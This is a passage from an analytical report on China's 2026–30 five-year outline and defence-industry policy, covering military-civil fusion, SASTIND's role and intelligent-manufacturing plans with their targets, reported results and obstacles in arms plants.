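The outline covers defence in chapters 55 and 56, which K. Tristan Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares with the two previous outlines. A passage on "accelerating the construction of advanced combat forces" (加快先进战斗力建设) covers unmanned and intelligent warfare, the upgrading of traditional forces, the development of data resources and an "intelligentized military system". Tang counts these among the items new to five-year plans under Xi. But the outline for 2021–25 already called for intelligentized weapons, so the change is mainly in scope, as planners now want AI and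 data throughout the military system.

Chapter 56 of the outline deals with fusion and, for the first time, calls for better "green channels" (绿色通道) to speed up spin-on. In Chinese administration, a green channel is a fast route through ordinary procedures, and the call for better ones implies that some already exist. Tang does not report which procedures a company could skip or how much time this would save. SASTIND could not open such a route alone, because it shares control of licensing with the military and provincial offices.

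The chapter also covers, for the first time, how the armed forces submit their requirements for defence development. This fits a new passage in chapter 55 on "strategic management", by which the PLA means a continuous cycle of setting requirements, planning, budgeting, carrying out the work and assessing it. If the cycle works, SASTIND and the conglomerates should receive clearer and steadier orders. The outline contains less new material on the defence industry itself. Tang lists the defence science, technology and industry system among the topics that the planners carried over from earlier outlines.

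Some of the additions on fusion were not in the Party's late-2025 recommendations for the outline. Tang infers that they came from local governments and companies rather than from the military leadership, since the military probably supplied most of the recommendations on defence. The inference is plausible for spin-on, where companies have the most to gain, but Tang offers no direct evidence of who wrote the passages.

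The outline's civilian chapters also cover technologies that arms makers use. In the passages that Liao translates, planners call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, industrial machine tools, advanced instruments and basic software. In the passage on the "AI Plus" initiative, they direct AI to science, industry, culture, public welfare and social governance, but not to defence. They kept military AI to the defence chapters, much as the State Council had left it out of its "AI Plus" opinions the year before.

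Tang does not mention a matching plan for the defence industry. Such a plan could come late, as it did for 2016–20, and a similar delay would put its formal approval in the autumn of 2027. A development plan for commercial space, one of SASTIND's own fields, was still in preparation on 1 December 2026, when Yicai reported that Shan Zhongde, SASTIND's director since 2025, had called for faster work on it.

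| Period | National outline | Defence-industry plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–20 | Separate part on coordinating economic development and defence; military robots and commercial AI among its projects | Six tasks, announced by early 2016; formal adoption in September 2017 |
| 2021–25 | Integrated mechanization, informatization and intelligentization; AI among the fields for fusion | Singh and Tang do not describe one |
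| 2026–30 | Unmanned and intelligent warfare; an "intelligentized military system"; "green channels" for spin-on | Tang does not describe one |

### Does repetition mean failure?

Tang argues that the repetition of policies shows how little past reforms achieved. In the 2021 outline, planners wanted to "accelerate the modernization of military theory". In 2026 they kept this goal and added a special programme for it, which Tang takes as a sign that the leadership was dissatisfied with the results. He reads the green channels the same way, because the government would not need an exceptional route for civilian firms if they could already enter military work easily.

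But five-year plans normally repeat earlier ones, as Tang acknowledges. They always contain goals that officials cannot complete in five years, and stable priorities help the armed forces to develop steadily. Strategic deterrence also recurs from one outline to the next, and few analysts would infer that China's missile programme has failed. Planners would repeat a successful long-term policy as readily as an unsuccessful one, so repetition alone is weak evidence of success or failure.

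The evidence that spin-on has had weak results is stronger, because it does not depend on the wording of plans. In 2019 the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned that the policy was moving slowly or had stalled in some regions, although civilian firms in theory had full access to military programmes. Tang reports that officials were still working to improve supplier certification in 2025. The obstacles are also old. Cheung writes that Hu Jintao's attempt to deepen civil-military integration from 2007 stalled partly because the two sectors lacked common standards, and the outline for 2026–30 still lists standards.

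Military-civil fusion has made progress, though slowly. By 2023 and 2024, civilian companies were winning hundreds of AI-related PLA contracts, although most of the money went to state firms. Kania doubts that fusion will ever give the Party the seamless integration it wants, but calls it "a critical enabler of China's rise as a global military power". Tang likewise thinks China's military made substantial progress over the past decade despite inefficiencies in the system.

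Tang expects better results from the plan for 2026–30, because the leadership has supported it with binding regulations and has purged senior officers. He thinks that if officials carry it out fully, China's military power could grow faster than before, especially in joint operations and fusion. For the defence industry, the regulations he cites give this forecast little support. They deal with military theory, fuel supplies, Party discipline in the armed forces and legal cases that involve both military and civilian prosecutors. None of them would help a software company get a weapons licence or a conglomerate automate a factory. The purges might make officials more obedient, but they have also reached the PLA's Equipment Development Department and SASTIND's deputy head, and officials who fear investigation may be slow to approve an unfamiliar supplier.

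## Intelligent manufacturing policy in the defence sector

China's defence industry has long been weak in high-end manufacturing, which Cheung calls its "Achilles' heel". In February 2016 Zhang Kejian, a deputy director of SASTIND, told civilian suppliers to concentrate on key materials and basic products for which China depended on others, according to the March issue of the agency's magazine, 国防科技工业.

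Another article in that issue describes the problem at Suzhou Saifei, which makes silicon carbide fibre, a heat-resistant material for aerospace and nuclear equipment. Foreign suppliers would not sell China the fibre or the technology. The company also could not buy much of the machinery it needed, so its engineers built their own.

### SASTIND's project for 2025

The State Council issued Made in China 2025, a general industrial plan, in May 2015. Its ten priority fields include aerospace, advanced ships, and machine tools and robots. The plan's main direction is intelligent manufacturing, according to *Ten-Year Review and Future Prospect of Intelligent Manufacturing Development in China* (Su, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The term means production in which design, machines and management are digitized, networked and partly run by software that learns and decides. Cheung writes that the defence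 industry features prominently in the plan, especially in space and aviation.

In 2015–16 SASTIND put together a defence counterpart to Made in China 2025, the plan to upgrade China's industrial equipment and reduce the country's dependence on foreign core technology. Cheung, who translates the counterpart's name as the "Defense S&T Industry Strong Basic Engineering Project 2025", says the two were closely aligned. He does not give the project's tasks, budget or targets.

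"Strong basic" in the project's name very probably translates 强基 ("strengthening the base"), which is also the name of a national industrial programme. In the February 2016 issue of 国防科技工业, Pan Zhuhua and Huang Bin of SASTIND's safety and secrecy department list the weak points of Chinese manufacturing as basic parts, materials, processes and technology, along with quality control. If SASTIND's project followed the national one, it mainly addressed these weaknesses, and automation was at most a part of it.

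Wan Gang, head of the China Institute of Atomic Energy, wanted a broader programme. He told the magazine in March 2016 that research in the field still followed engineering projects and assigned tasks, and that strengthening the base should also include basic science and better research facilities.

At the defence industry's 2016 work conference, officials called on firms to carry out Made in China 2025. The fields they listed were largely civilian, such as nuclear energy, satellite applications, civil aircraft and advanced ships. For arms makers, the policy was therefore about new products as well as better factories.

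### Digital production in arms plants

An article by Tang Wenxian in the March 2016 issue of 国防科技工业 gives the most detailed account of what the policy meant for arms plants. Tang worked at a military-civil integration institute of CCID, a research organization under MIIT, so the article is advice from outside SASTIND, not an order to factories.

According to Tang Wenxian, arms plants already widely used software for design, engineering analysis, process planning and machining. But the programs were seldom connected, and the industry as a whole was still moving from "mechanical" to "digital" production. The government had supported this change through research projects, the construction of development facilities, technical upgrades for batch production and special demonstration projects.

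The article recommends that a weapon begin as a complete digital prototype. Engineers would test it in simulation before building a physical one, and the same data would then guide production, testing, maintenance and training. A data centre for the whole industry would collect and analyse information from the factories. The programme would produce intelligentized factories rather than intelligentized weapons. Most of it is digitization, and only the last stage introduces software that learns.

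Tang Wenxian looked to the United States for models. Boeing reportedly cut development time by 30 per cent and development costs by half on the 777 and 787 airliners, partly by assembling the whole aircraft on computers first. In 2014 the Pentagon led the creation of a digital manufacturing institute, with $70 million of public money over five years and $250 million from the institute's members.

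The main Chinese example is AVIC's helicopter maker Changhe. It started digital manufacturing with its work on the S-92, an American helicopter, and adopted the French design program CATIA. Changhe based production on electronic data for the first time. Workers moved from ordinary to numerically controlled machine tools, and from measuring by hand to using coordinate measuring machines and laser trackers. Changhe then developed its own system to track each aircraft through 27 stations, from riveting to delivery. It also built a virtual-reality room where staff could try out the cockpit and practise maintenance at full scale. The article does not report whether any of these changes saved time or money or reduced defects.

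The magazine mentions smaller steps elsewhere:

- The missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry ran an online platform through which firms could share manufacturing capacity.
- The ordnance conglomerate had three research centres for advanced defence manufacturing. One of its subsidiaries, Wuhan Heavy Duty Machine Tool, also won an order worth 80 million yuan for a machine tool.
- Jiangnan Shipyard began to use a 6,000-tonne press that bends hull plates into complex curves under computer control, a job that shipyards had previously done by hand. The press was a project of a national civilian research programme.

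Pan and Huang, the two SASTIND officials, were more cautious about intelligent manufacturing. Writing about industry in general, they complained that firms had bought management software without connecting it to production, some only to appear modern. They recommended state support and pilot projects but wanted each firm to choose when to invest, because a company might still be earning good money from its older equipment.

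### Civilian plans for aircraft and ships

Quotas and other numerical targets come from civilian policy. MIIT and the finance ministry issued the intelligent manufacturing plan for 2016–20 (*智能制造发展规划（2016-2020年）*) and were responsible for carrying it out. MIIT and seven other bodies followed it with the plan for 2021–25 (*“十四五”智能制造发展规划*). The latest policy is the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which eight bodies completed in December 2025 and MIIT published on 7 January 2026.

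| Policy | Issuers | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent manufacturing plan, 2016–20 | MIIT and the finance ministry | In key sectors by 2020: digital design tools in over 70% of firms, numerical control of over 50% of key processes, digital workshops or smart factories in over 20% |
| Intelligent manufacturing plan, 2021–25 | MIIT and seven others, including SASAC | By 2025: 70% of larger manufacturers largely digitized and networked, over 500 demonstration factories |
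| "AI + Manufacturing" opinions | MIIT and seven others, including SASAC | By 2027: three to five general-purpose large models in deep use, 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 datasets, 500 typical applications |

SASTIND did not issue any of the three documents, but as with the 2017 AI plan, it could still have helped prepare them. It matters more for the defence conglomerates that their owner, SASAC, signed the last two.

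SASTIND was, however, one of fifteen bodies that jointly issued the robot industry plan for 2021–25 in December 2021. The plan calls for the industry's revenue to grow by more than 20 per cent a year and for the number of robots per manufacturing worker to double by 2025. SASTIND therefore took a formal part in civilian automation policy, but its signature is not evidence of how many robots the arms plants installed.

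All these targets cover manufacturing as a whole or broad civilian sectors, and none is specific to the defence industry. Officials could therefore meet the 70 per cent target for 2025 even if no arms plants were digitized.

China's intelligent manufacturing plans cover technologies that arms makers use. The plan for 2016–20 lists aviation equipment and advanced ships among its key sectors. The plan for 2021–25 is more detailed, calling for machines that lay, form and inspect large composite parts for aircraft and spacecraft, intelligent assembly equipment for aerospace, and laser-welding systems for ship plates. It also calls for leading aerospace and shipbuilding firms to set up digital platforms that connect them with their suppliers.

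The 2026 opinions add large AI models and agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks with some independence). In aerospace, MIIT wants software that combines aerodynamic data with fluid mechanics to automatically revise the shapes of fuselages and wings, which should shorten testing. Agents would be used in design, production, maintenance and management, and AI would help to machine and assemble large parts, inspect 3D-printed ones, and assemble and test spacecraft. Shipyards are to use AI for cutting, welding, spraying and logistics.

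The opinions do not distinguish civil from military aircraft, and a program that improves an airliner's wing could in principle improve a bomber's. MIIT also encourages centrally owned state enterprises, which include the defence conglomerates, to try the technology first and to offer places to use it at scale. This gives AVIC or a state shipbuilder a reason to take part, but does not assign either of them weapons work.

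### How a target reaches an aircraft plant

How national targets are passed down to an individual factory, such as AVIC's Changhe plant, is only partly public. Under the 2021–25 plan, MIIT leads the work, other ministries act within their own powers, and local governments add supporting policies. The plan encourages firms that can afford it to spend more on technical upgrades, but it does not set quotas for individual plants.

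Pressure on the plant probably comes through its owners. SASAC, which co-issued the plan, could ask AVIC for progress reports or assess its managers partly on digitization. AVIC would then set tasks for its subsidiaries. This is an inference from the ownership, and the plan does not describe this process.

The plan is clearer about funding for ordinary production. It offers support from national research programmes, tax relief on research spending, help for buyers of newly developed equipment, industrial funds and longer-term bank loans. It has no budget of its own for factory upgrades, so the plant or AVIC would presumably pay for most of a civil helicopter line.

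A weapons production line probably has another source of money. The funding channels that Tang Wenxian lists include technical upgrades for batch production, and SASTIND controls the sale of state-funded weapons machinery. This suggests that the state pays for at least some of the machines and that SASTIND has a say in choosing them. SASTIND's large research budget is weaker evidence, because a grant to develop a technology does not pay for re-equipping a factory.

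The plan for 2021–25 encourages outside organizations to assess firms' progress in intelligent manufacturing, and Su and colleagues report that 150,000 manufacturers have used the national assessment model. An assessor could inspect a civil production line without much difficulty, but would presumably need security clearance to inspect a weapons line, and the plant would be unlikely to publish the result. At Changhe, the military inspects each military aircraft before delivery. These inspections cover the helicopter rather than the factory's systems, so the military can accept a good helicopter from a factory whose computers do not share data.

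### Results

The government reports large gains from intelligent manufacturing. Under the plan for 2016–20, pilot projects were expected to raise productivity by 20 per cent, shorten product development by 20 per cent and reduce the share of defective products by 10 per cent. According to the next plan, the actual averages were 45, 35 and 35 per cent respectively.

In 2024, China began sorting smart factories into four grades. According to later figures from Su and colleagues, it had more than 35,000 at the basic grade, 8,000 at the advanced grade and 500 at the "excellence" grade, and officials had chosen 15 candidates for the top grade. On average, the excellence-grade factories reduced defect rates by 45.4 per cent and development times by 29 per cent.

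These figures provide little information about arms plants. Aerospace and shipbuilding firms took part in the 2015–18 pilots, so some of the gains may have come from defence conglomerates, but the averages combine them with makers of cars and appliances. Officials also chose factories that were already strong. The figures compare each factory with its own past, not with similar factories outside the scheme, so they probably overstate what an average plant would gain.

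The best figures from a firm close to defence work come from the article on Suzhou Saifei. The company rebuilt or connected more than 570 machines and control points and added over 400 points on each line. The share of top-grade fibre rose by more than 25 per cent, costs fell by 22 per cent, and the lines needed two-thirds fewer workers. However, Saifei is a materials supplier, not a conglomerate, and the article is openly admiring. Fibre production is also a continuous process, which is easier to automate than assembling a helicopter.

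### Obstacles

One obstacle is small production runs. A car maker can spread the cost of an automated line over hundreds of thousands of vehicles, but arms plants make complex products in small numbers and often change them. AI inspection also usually needs many examples of faulty parts to learn from, which a short run may not supply. Su and colleagues expect that modular lines, which workers can rearrange, will help with small batches. They also cite a 2021 paper on flexible production for customized orders by Shan Zhongde, SASTIND's director, so he knows the problem well, though the agency may not have solved it.

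Poor coordination has been another difficulty. Tang Wenxian writes that companies within a conglomerate, and even departments within a company, bought their own systems with different data formats and standards. A design office could produce a digital model that the workshop's software could not read. These systems are expensive to replace once a plant depends on them.

Secrecy makes it harder to connect machines in arms plants. A networked machine tool can leak the shape of the part it is cutting, and an outsider who gains access to it might alter the part. Tang Wenxian therefore wanted secrecy standards for cloud computing, wireless links, satellite positioning and data centres, and treated security as a precondition for intelligent manufacturing. In its 2026 opinions, MIIT wants industrial AI agents to run in the cloud, which makes the problem worse. Arms plants would more likely use servers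 with an AI model already installed, which the opinions also promote, because they could keep them on a closed network.

Foreign software and equipment add to the risk. In 2016 arms plants still relied on foreign control chips, operating systems, databases and design tools, and Changhe's use of CATIA shows how extensive this reliance could be. A foreign supplier could refuse updates or, as Chinese planners fear, leave a backdoor in the system. Digitization could increase the dependence on foreign technology that SASTIND's 2025 project was presumably meant to reduce.

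Progress has probably been slower in software than in equipment. The plan for 2016–20 called for Chinese suppliers to meet more than half of domestic demand for intelligent manufacturing equipment and more than 30 per cent of demand for core software by 2020. The next plan reports that they met the equipment target but gives no result for software. Its targets for 2025 are over 70 per cent for equipment and over 50 per cent for industrial software.
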